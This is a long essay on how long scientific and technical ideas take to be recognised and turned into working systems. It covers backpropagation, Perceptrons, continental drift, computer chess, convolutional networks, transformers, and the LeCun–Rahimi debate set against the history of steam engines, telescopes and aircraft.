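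Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, came much closer to neural networks. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, he worked out backpropagation in 1971 and struggled to publish it until about 1982. His 1974 thesis presented it mainly as a way to fit forecasting models in the social sciences.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method in 1982 without knowing of Werbos's work. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature* in 1986, with examples of hidden units learning useful features that nobody had specified. From then on, neural-network researchers used it widely.

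Researchers still dispute who deserves the credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher, has long argued that Linnainmaa does, because he was the first to publish the general algorithm, and that later authors should have cited him. The essay credits Linnainmaa with priority but not with influence on neural networks, and credits Werbos with both. Rumelhart accepted that others had come first, but said of his own group, "we not only discovered them, but we realized what we could do with them". These claims are compatible because they concern different achievements. Linnainmaa has the best claim to the general algorithm, Werbos to its early use for learning from data, and Rumelhart's group to showing neural-network researchers in 1986 what it could do.

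Measured to 1986, the recognition lag is 16 years from Linnainmaa's thesis and 12 from Werbos's. The essay found that hardly anyone cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s, so a search for sleeping beauties based on citations would date its awakening to about 40 years after it appeared, when researchers had been using the method for more than two decades. Such late citations reflect the dispute over credit, not when the idea spread.

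When several people discover an idea independently, it usually suggests that the idea was easy to reach and that losing any one paper would have delayed the field only a little. In genetics, for example, three botanists reached Mendel's results in the same year. In neural networks, however, people repeatedly discovered backpropagation over 16 years, and it had little effect. Most of them were working on other problems, and an engineer using the method to improve a chemical plant had no reason to tell psychologists about it. The field lacked someone who both knew the method and wanted to train a network with several layers.

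When Rumelhart told Hinton about backpropagation in 1982, Hinton first explained why it couldn't work, then objected that it would get stuck at solutions that were better than their neighbours but not the best available. He then tried it on one obscure effect, failed to get the result he wanted, and lost interest. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a kind of network he had helped invent, and spent more than a year trying to improve its training. When he returned to backpropagation and asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, all the students refused because real neurons don't work that way. Rumelhart himself had slides ready on backpropagation for a meeting in 1983 but gave a talk on a different method. Terrence Sejnowski, another inventor of the Boltzmann machine, tried backpropagation after Rumelhart showed it to him and found it about ten times faster.

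### The dispute over *Perceptrons*

Many histories of AI attribute the long wait for multilayer networks to *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, which had a single adjustable layer, could not do certain simple tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. To compute this, a unit that switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold must stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed the threshold. But then their sum exceeds it too, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. A network with a second layer can solve the problem, but Rosenblatt had no reliable way to train both layers.

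Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that neural-network research was already in serious trouble by the mid-1960s, several years before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out. Minsky had been making many of the same arguments in public debates with Rosenblatt since the late 1950s. This timing doesn't fit the usual story, in which the book convinced researchers that neural networks were a dead end and the field stood still until backpropagation revived it. Olazaran concludes that the book gave a final push to a decline that was well under way.

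He also shows that the dispute was partly about money. Minsky told him that neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" but did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the research, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting funds and effort. Both men favoured symbolic AI, which competed for the same funds.

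How much the book claimed is also contested. Its proofs covered perceptrons with one adjustable layer. In Minsky and Papert's judgement, networks with more layers would also be a sterile subject, but they had not proved this. Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale in which he had been cast, and maintained that the book had shown much less than people thought. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the stronger reading took hold because symbolic AI was becoming the established approach, and a story in which its rival had failed for good helped to justify its position. Olazaran adds that researchers rewrote this official history once neural networks came back in the late 1980s.

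The proof about "exclusive or" is correct whoever won the argument, and training several layers was difficult. Olazaran's sociological approach therefore goes too far here in ruling out technical superiority as an explanation for why a controversy ended, on the grounds that the controversy itself decides which side is superior. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who built a rival to the perceptron in the early 1960s, tried for years to train two layers and gave up independently of Minsky and Papert. Widrow later said that backpropagation would not have worked with their abrupt on-off units.

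The book probably lengthened the later wait, since a student in the 1970s had little reason to join a field that leading figures had written off, but nobody can say by how many years. It cannot have delayed recognition of the training method in the 1960s, because no one had published the method yet. The field's failure to notice it began only after 1970.

### Continental drift

Geologists took far longer to accept that continents move. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that today's continents had once formed a single landmass. Most geologists came to agree only in the second half of the 1960s, about 55 years later.

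Wegener had a good deal of evidence from the start. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and some rock formations seem to continue from one to the other. Both continents have fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic. Ancient glaciers also left marks in places that are now hot, such as India.

Wegener lacked a plausible cause for continental drift. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. Wegener also believed that measurements of longitude showed Greenland moving west by metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres at most. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better cause, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but he could not test it.

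The decisive evidence was on the ocean floor, which nobody could yet examine. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field has reversed many times. If new sea floor forms along a ridge and spreads outwards, the rock should have matching magnetic stripes on either side. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this argument in 1963. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had reached it independently, but two journals had rejected his paper. Ship measurements from the South Pacific, published in 1966, showed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern across a ridge, and most of the remaining opposition ended within a few years.

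Scholars still debate whether the long resistance was reasonable. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the lack of a known cause cannot fully explain it, because geologists had accepted the ice ages before anyone knew what caused them. She traces much of the American resistance to beliefs about how geologists ought to work, such as a distrust of starting from a grand theory. The rival explanation for the fossils was also seriously flawed, because it relied on land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean, and continental rock is too light to sink. Withholding belief in the 1920s was reasonable, because the forces Wegener proposed and his best measurement were both wrong. But the fossils and the rocks still needed an explanation, so it was unreasonable to dismiss the idea outright.

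People had much weaker grounds for doubting backpropagation than continental drift. Wegener's critics could not have settled the matter in 1925, because no one had the instruments to map magnetism across an ocean floor, whereas Hinton's students could have tested their objections with a short program. Their resistance did less harm, though, because testing was easy enough for a few enthusiasts to prove the others wrong within three or four years. AI ideas that researchers can test quickly should therefore spend less time in dispute than ideas in geology, but this advantage shrinks when a fair test needs a very large computer.

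### The wait for a Nobel prize

Prizes are another sign of recognition, and the wait for them has grown. Santo Fortunato and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2014 that Nobel prizes increasingly came more than 20 years after the discovery.

| Prize | Before 1940 | Since 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 45% |

Physics went from the shortest delays to the longest. Nobel Prizes go only to living people, and according to one calculation, if the trend continued, the typical would-be winner at the end of the century would die before receiving one.

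The delays may have grown because important discoveries have become rarer, so committees reach further back for them, or because there are now more good candidates than prizes, so candidates wait longer. The delays alone don't show which explanation is right, or whether researchers themselves have become slower to recognise a discovery.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics shows that a prize can come long after other researchers recognise the work. John Hopfield shared it for a network, published 42 years earlier in 1982, that can restore a stored pattern from a damaged version. His paper had drawn many physicists into the subject within a few years. Hinton was rewarded chiefly for the Boltzmann machine of 1985, after a wait of 39 years. He had set it aside in favour of backpropagation, though he still called it "the nicest piece of theory I'll ever do". The 2025 physics prize followed a similar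 wait outside AI, rewarding experiments on electrical circuits from 1984 and 1985.

AI also produced one of the quickest recent Nobel Prizes. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, only four years after it won a protein-prediction contest in 2020. The organisers compared each prediction with a shape that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so chemists could see at once how accurate the system was. There was no comparable test for Hopfield's and Hinton's networks in the 1980s, and outsiders recognised their importance only after deep learning had succeeded.

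## From published idea to working system

Researchers published most of the ideas behind today's AI systems years before anyone could make them work well. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) estimates that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that neural networks took about sixty. This implementation lag can occur because researchers lack data or computing power, or because the idea itself still needs work. The cause matters for forecasting because a company can often assemble a dataset in a year or two but can't schedule the discovery of a better algorithm.

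### Six milestones and their datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, suggested in 2016 that a lack of data often limited AI progress. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, he calculated how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six well-known AI successes.

| Milestone | Algorithm | Its age in years | Dataset | Its age in years |
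|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and word-like units from the web and news | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
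| Google's GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |
| Average | | 18 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross claimed only that datasets "might have been limiting factors". If they were, he thought, work on datasets could bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than work on algorithms alone.

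The ages of the algorithms and the datasets are not really comparable. Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from its first publication, even where the system used a later variant, but he dated some datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents count as one year old because of an update in 2010, although their sources included Wikipedia, which began in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971.

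Datasets could also be recent because people tend to pay for them when a method looks ready to use them. A large dataset can cost a great deal, whereas publishing an algorithm costs little. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its success. If this is the usual pattern, the gap between dataset and success will be short even when something other than a lack of data caused the long wait.

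Wissner-Gross's comparison also leaves out computing power. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about 500-fold in 18 years, so an algorithm that was too slow on the computers of its day would show the same long delay. He also chose only six examples, all of them successes, so hindsight may have influenced his selection.

Some of the entries are doubtful too. Wissner-Gross described the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but in 2016 Microsoft researchers announced human-level transcription of telephone conversations as a first. The Arcade Learning Environment is a simulator that produces new game images for as long as it runs, so the amount of training data depended largely on computing power. The history of computer chess shows that the grandmaster games are an even weaker example.

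### Chess from 1950 to 1997

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described the basic method of computer chess long before any machine could use it to beat a strong player. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed a program that scores each position by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as badly placed pawns and the number of moves available. The program then looks ahead on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first.

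The computation needed grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are nearly a billion ways to play the next three moves for each side. Even if the program took only a millionth of a second per position, which Shannon considered very optimistic, it would need more than 16 minutes for every move and would still play weakly. He recommended a selective search, which examines only the promising moves and follows checks and captures further than quiet moves.

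Early chess programmers had little choice but to search selectively. According to *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence*, Alex Bernstein's 1957 program ran on a computer that performed about 42,000 operations a second, and the program considered only seven moves in each position. It looked two moves ahead for each side, so it had to score 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions instead of the roughly 810,000 in a full search. However, it might discard the best move at the start.

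Programmers then found alpha-beta search, a shortcut that gives the same result as a full search. Once the program has found a move worth +1, it can drop any other move as soon as it finds one reply that leaves White at −7, because Black's remaining replies can't make that move any better for White. In the best case, this cuts a full search of three moves for each side from 729 million final positions to about 54,000. Shannon had found full searches impractical, but by the 1970s better algorithms and faster machines had made them stronger than selective ones, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*.

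In 1988 Deep Thought, which searched up to about 700,000 positions a second, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Several of its designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which searched about 200 million positions a second using 480 special chess chips. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

Other end dates are just as defensible. Shannon's stated aim was "a tolerably good game of chess", and the chess master David Levy thought no program was worth a formal challenge match until about 1977, which would make the wait 27 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the first machine rating above that of any human to 2006, 56 years after Shannon's paper.

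Deep Blue's database of grandmaster games helped it, but only in the opening. The program gave a bonus, worth up to half a pawn, to moves that strong players had often chosen. In the second game of the 1997 match, the database supplied eight moves in a row without any search, but Kasparov departed from the recorded games on move 19. The team had introduced the technique in 1991, three years after Deep Thought beat a grandmaster without it. The six years in Wissner-Gross's table are therefore the age of the technique, not of the data, since publishers had been printing master games for more than a century. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) attributed the success of game-playing programs to a better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and faster hardware, without mentioning data.

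The evidence for computing power is much stronger. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examined chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in their strength. Ten times as much computation was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. A player with that advantage should score about 80 per cent against the weaker opponent. However, algorithms also improved over those decades, so these figures probably include some of their effect.

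A 2020 experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang*, separated the effects of hardware and algorithms by running a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, with its search cut down to what older computers could manage. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 1994 desktop processor. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put its rating at about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop. Better algorithms therefore had the same effect as about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. The experiment may have assumed more memory than old machines had. Progress in chess needed both faster computers and better algorithms, and the faster computers helped people find the algorithms. Stockfish's programmers found many of their improvements by running huge numbers of test games on fast computers, which nobody could have done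 in 1994.

### Convolutional networks and the hardware lottery

A convolutional network recognises an object wherever it appears in an image. It slides the same small feature detector, such as one for a vertical edge, across the whole image. Later layers combine simple features into larger ones and ignore small differences in their positions. Sharing a detector also reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. A detector that covers a 5-by-5 patch has 25 weights no matter how many positions it is used at, while separate detectors for 100 positions would need 2,500.

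Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, described a network of this kind in *Neocognitron* (1980). The network learned without being told the right answers. In a computer simulation, each cell in its last layer came to respond to a single pattern, wherever the pattern appeared and despite small changes in its shape and size. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar network on 7,291 handwritten digits from American mail. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread about 5 per cent of new digits.

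Banks were using a later version of LeCun's network to read cheques by the second half of the 1990s, so for handwriting the lag from his paper was less than ten years. For ordinary photographs, the lag was 23 years from LeCun's paper and 32 from Fukushima's. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had about 60 million weights, compared with roughly 10,000 in LeCun's. Its makers trained it on 1.2 million photographs, which took between five and six days on two graphics cards.

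*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes much of the delay to the computers available at the time. An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suitable hardware can do thousands of these multiplications at once, but ordinary processors work through instructions more or less in sequence. In the 2000s, researchers began to use graphics chips for neural networks, which engineers had developed to do many simple calculations in parallel for video games and animation.

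In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could pick out cats. Hooker reports that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Engineers had built machines for AI in the 1980s, but most of these suited the logic languages of symbolic AI, and too few sold to pay for further development.

Computing power was still only part of the problem. ImageNet appeared in 2009, two years after the chipmaker Nvidia released software that made its graphics chips much easier to program for work other than graphics. Because data and computing power arrived at almost the same time, the history alone can't show which mattered more. Algorithms had also improved. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained LeCun's 1989 network on a laptop in about 90 seconds, then used later training methods to cut its errors by about 60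 per cent on the same data.

Hooker expects the lottery to continue as companies design chips around today's neural networks. Her main example is the capsule network of 2017, which was meant to handle rotated objects, and the way an object's parts fit together, better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that most AI researchers use. Capsule networks may be a good idea that needs different hardware, or they may just be a poor idea. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and almost any failure could be blamed on hardware in this way. Testing that explanation is expensive, because a new generation of chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

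### Attention and step-by-step reasoning

The transformer went from idea to striking results much faster. In 2014, translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it. That year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which lets the network draw on every word of the original sentence as it produces each word of the translation. The network scores each original word, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the words' numerical representations. A word with score s gets a weight of eˢ divided by the sum of e to the power of every score, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

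Translation networks still processed words one after another, which left much of a graphics chip idle. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which relies on attention and can process all the words of a training text at once. Their largest model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips, and it outperformed the best earlier systems at translating English into German and French. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a transformer trained with about 14,000 times as much computation. It could attempt many new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 came three years after the transformer and six years after attention.

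Step-by-step reasoning went from published idea to working system faster still, in less than three years. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that a large language model did better at mathematics if its prompt contained worked solutions. Without retraining, the share of school-level word problems that their largest model solved rose from 18 to 57 per cent. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a competition for strong high-school students, up from 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

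These waits look short partly because they are measured from a recent ingredient. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* traces the kind of reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to methods from 1992, which makes the wait 32 years. The choice of starting date can also make convolutional networks look fast. The ImageNet winner of 2012 relied on dropout, a way of training that switches off random parts of the network, and its inventors first described it that same year, so the lag measured from dropout is zero. Wissner-Gross's rule of counting from the original algorithm would add decades to the recent cases.

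Freethink also updates the argument about data, saying that each recent advance opened up a new source of training data, namely labelled images, web text, human ratings of answers, and programs that can check an answer. Web text doesn't fit this argument well. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but Google had already collected 1.8 trillion words and similar units by 2005, according to Wissner-Gross's essay. A shortage of text therefore can't explain why GPT-3 took another 15 years. The article also dates learning from human ratings to 2022, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, so it took five years to produce a widely useful chatbot.

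### Whether the lag has shortened

Censoring could explain why AI ideas now seem to reach working systems faster than they used to. Slow ideas from recent years have not had time to succeed, so only the fast ones are counted. Suppose that half the good ideas of every year take 4 years to work and the other half take 24, so the average lag is always 14 years. Someone who looks in 2026 at the ideas of 2015 will find only the fast half, and will measure an average lag of 4 years.

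Grouping ideas by the year in which they began to work avoids this mistake but causes another if the number of ideas is growing. If half of good ideas take four years to work and half take 24, and researchers publish 10 per cent more of them each year, then the ideas that start to work this year include nearly seven from four years ago for every one from 24 years ago. Their average lag is 6.6 years, although no idea has moved any faster. A fair test would fix a list of ideas in advance for each period and compare the share that worked within, say, five years.

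Still, the time from published idea to working system has probably shortened somewhat. A researcher with a new way of training transformers can use existing chips, software and data, and large companies have strong reasons to try it at once. Brooks describes a "gold rush phase" after a technology first works in the laboratory, when major refinements of essentially the same idea arrive every six months or so. The transformer and reasoning models fit this description if the underlying idea is the neural network. They are weak evidence of how long a quite different idea would take.

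Self-driving cars show that some ideas in AI still take decades to become working systems. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and first rode in one of Google's in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the city's cars. The lag is at least 25 years and may not be over, depending on how well and how widely a self-driving car has to drive to count as working.

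### Engineering, medicine and physics

Long waits between an idea and a working machine are common outside AI. George Cayley published the basic design of a fixed-wing aircraft in 1809 and 1810, more than 90 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The wait is often shorter when measured from the time the necessary parts became available. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, took this approach in 2026 by asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, when each of 166 inventions first became possible. More than half appeared within ten years of when, by the model's estimate, they had become straightforward to invent.

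Powered flight required a light enough engine. The economist Alex Tabarrok recounts in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) that such engines appeared around 1880, making the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane. The Wright brothers flew about 15 years after that. Other inventions, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, also came much later than they could have. Medical inventions had the longest delays in Potter's results.

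These dates are weak evidence. Claude had information on when each invention actually appeared, and was probably trained on histories that present each one as the natural next step after what came just before. Nobody can check when an invention first became possible the way they can check a publication date. The list also includes only things that somebody eventually invented. Potter published his prompt and the model's full answers, so others can at least see the reasoning and try another model.

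Convolutional networks don't look slow by Potter's measure. Graphics chips became practical for general calculation around 2007 and ImageNet appeared in 2009, so success in 2012 came within five years of both. The implementation lag is much longer because Fukushima and LeCun, like Cayley, had the idea before the equipment existed. Their early start makes AI look slower by that measure, but it didn't delay the working system.

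Medicine offers a closer match to Wissner-Gross's figures. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) took treatments that very highly cited clinical studies had found effective and traced each back to its first description. The median wait was 24 years, and the middle half ranged from 14 to 44 years. This is longer than Wissner-Gross's average of 18, but six hand-picked AI successes can't establish that AI is faster. Some of the medical delay is also deliberate. Doctors have to follow patients for years to find out whether a drug is safe and effective, while an AI developer can test a new model in days.

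Both figures come from tracing successes backwards. In an earlier study, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and other colleagues worked forwards from 101 papers, published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors saw clear promise of a new treatment or means of prevention. About twenty years later, five of the findings had led to a licensed use, and only one of those was widely used. Most of the promising ideas had failed or not yet reached licensed use, and a median taken from successful treatments leaves them all out. A list of promising AI papers from the same years would probably show something similar.

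Physicists have sometimes waited even longer to test a prediction, because they first had to build the instrument. In 1964 several theorists proposed a mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, and Peter Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. Physicists could not calculate the particle's mass from the theory, so they did not know how powerful an accelerator they would need. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, they searched unsuccessfully with one collider until 2000. They found the particle in 2012 with a more powerful one, the Large Hadron Collider, 48 years after the prediction.

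Physicists took 99 years to directly detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. By the 1980s, the shrinking orbit of a pair of dead stars had convinced most physicists that the waves were real. Direct detection required measuring a change in length far smaller than a proton across detector arms four kilometres long. The American observatory LIGO searched from 2002 to 2010 without finding any waves, and succeeded in September 2015 after engineers had rebuilt its detectors. Governments had to pay for these instruments because hardly anyone else had a use for them. Neural-network researchers also had to wait for hardware, but people who bought video games paid for much of its development.

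## How long theory took to follow practice in older fields

Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider and LIGO to test theories they already had. In deep learning the working systems came first, and AI researchers disagree about how much that matters. Ali Rahimi of Google and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued about it publicly in December 2017. LeCun argued from the history of technology, so readers can check his argument against the dates of older inventions and the theories that explained them.

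### The argument over alchemy

Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy in a speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where he was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he granted that alchemy partly worked, since alchemists had discovered medicines and ways of making glass. But they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought machine-learning researchers were similarly using methods they didn't understand, which worried him because their systems affected healthcare and elections.

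LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, because machines had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He listed the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He explained that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because, in his view, the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees.

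Rahimi replied within hours, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, that the problem was teaching rather than theory. He agreed that alchemical methods were important and added that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about the building blocks of a system, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by intuition. The following year, according to *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues proposed that researchers delete parts of an algorithm one at a time and test whether it still works. LeCun accepted the point about teaching but suspected that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist, just as no simple formula gives the motion of three bodies under gravity.

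By the end, the two men disagreed more about how to describe what researchers were doing than about what researchers should do. LeCun also later qualified his history slightly. In a seminar talk at the Institute for Advanced Study on 22 February 2019, he said that aerodynamics "largely" followed the aeroplane, and that trial and error is legitimate but inefficient.

### Steam engines before Carnot

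The steam engine is LeCun's best example. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that could pump water out of mines, but for more than a century no one could say how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. Newcomen did have some science to draw on, because physicists had been studying atmospheric pressure since the 1640s. His engine condensed steam to make a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down.

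Engineers measured progress by a steam engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how John Smeaton made a small model of Newcomen's engine and varied its parts one at a time, much as Rahimi later proposed for algorithms. In 1772 Smeaton built an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double the previous best. James Watt had patented a separate condenser in 1769, which removed the need to heat and cool the cylinder on every stroke. His engines reached 18 million and later 26 million.

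Watt inspected one of the best engines in Cornwall and reportedly said that no further improvement could be expected. According to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, the duty of Cornish engines rose four- or five-fold in less than half a century. In a passage quoted by the University of Houston, the science writer Dionysius Lardner reported a Cornish engine with a duty of 125 million.

Cornish engineers improved their steam engines without a theory. Coal was expensive in Cornwall because it came by sea from Wales, and from 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly report on the design and performance of the county's pumping engines. Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that these shared figures partly made up for the missing theory, because engineers could see which designs worked best and make small changes to them. The engines improved rapidly until about 1846, after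 which the gains became smaller.

Elsewhere in Britain, many engineers refused to believe the Cornish figures. One of them, G. H. Palmer, used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that could be neither created nor destroyed, to argue in 1838 that the figures were more than steam could physically achieve. This supports LeCun's warning about rejecting a method because theory can't account for it, since the engineers who trusted the wrong theory went on burning more coal than they needed to.

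### What Carnot's limit says

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, worked out why there must be a limit to how much work an engine can get from heat. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he complained that people were still trying to improve steam engines "almost by chance". He imagined an ideal engine that takes heat from a hot body, passes it to a cold one and can run backwards, using work to carry the same heat back.

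Suppose the ideal engine produces 16 units of work, and a better engine produces 20 from the same heat. Sixteen of those units could run the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body, leaving four units of work and everything else unchanged. Repeating this would give endless work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can produce more work from the same heat than the ideal one, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol vapour.

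Carnot's argument assumed that an engine passes on all the heat it receives. In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that heat and work can be converted into each other, so an engine uses up some of its heat. Rudolf Clausius rescued Carnot's conclusion in 1850 by adding the principle that heat does not pass from a cold body to a hot one by itself. The limit then takes a simple form:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

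Both temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent, of its heat into work. With steam at 140 °C, the limit rises to 24 per cent. A bushel of good coal releases roughly 900 million foot-pounds of energy, so Watt's duty of 26 million was about 3 per cent of that. With Carnot's limit, Watt could have seen that his engines could be much more efficient.

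Engineers could also use the theory to work out how to get that improvement. They should make the steam hotter, keep the condenser cool, and avoid direct contact between hot and cold parts, because heat that flows straight across does no work. Carnot pointed out that cold water entering a boiler wastes heat in this way, and suggested warming it first in a small extra engine. Steam power stations now routinely preheat their water with steam from the turbine. In the 1870s Carl von Linde used thermodynamics to design refrigerators, which are heat engines run backwards. Rudolf Diesel set out in the 1890s to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up the exact cycle, but his 1897 engine turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the time.

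Carnot printed 600 copies of his book at his own expense. According to Asimov Press, it was largely ignored until Émile Clapeyron drew attention to it in 1834. Most of the gains in steam engine efficiency in Cornwall were therefore made without his theory.

LeCun compared using only methods that theory can explain to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's reply on Windows on Theory, argues that under the light is a sensible place to begin if the aim is to understand the terrain. Carnot's method also supports this reply, since he began with an engine without friction or leaks and found a limit that applies to every real engine.

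### Telescopes

LeCun's claim about the telescope is much weaker. Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019) reports him saying that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. The first telescopes appeared in the Netherlands in 1608, and Galileo began building his own in 1609. In 1611, Johannes Kepler published an explanation of how they worked.

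Kepler had already explained in 1604 how the eye forms an image. To explain the telescope, he needed geometry and a rule for how much glass bends light. He approximated the rule by assuming that a ray entering glass at up to 30 degrees from the perpendicular bends by about a third of that angle. At 30 degrees this gives a bend of 10 degrees, compared with about 10.5 under the exact law for ordinary glass. Kepler used the theory to design a better telescope with two convex lenses, which became the standard type for astronomers.

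René Descartes published the exact law of refraction in 1637, and even counting to that date, the lag would be only 29 years. LeCun also mentioned lenses in general, which are a much better example. People had been wearing spectacles since the late thirteenth century, more than 300 years before Kepler explained them.

### Aircraft

In aviation, theory and practice developed at almost the same time. Martin Kutta published a theory of lift in Germany in 1902, the year before the Wright brothers made their first powered flight, and Nikolai Joukowski independently reached the general result in Russia in 1906. Their theory treats the air flowing past a wing as a steady stream combined with a circulation around the wing. The lift on each metre of wingspan equals the air's density times the stream's speed times the strength of the circulation.

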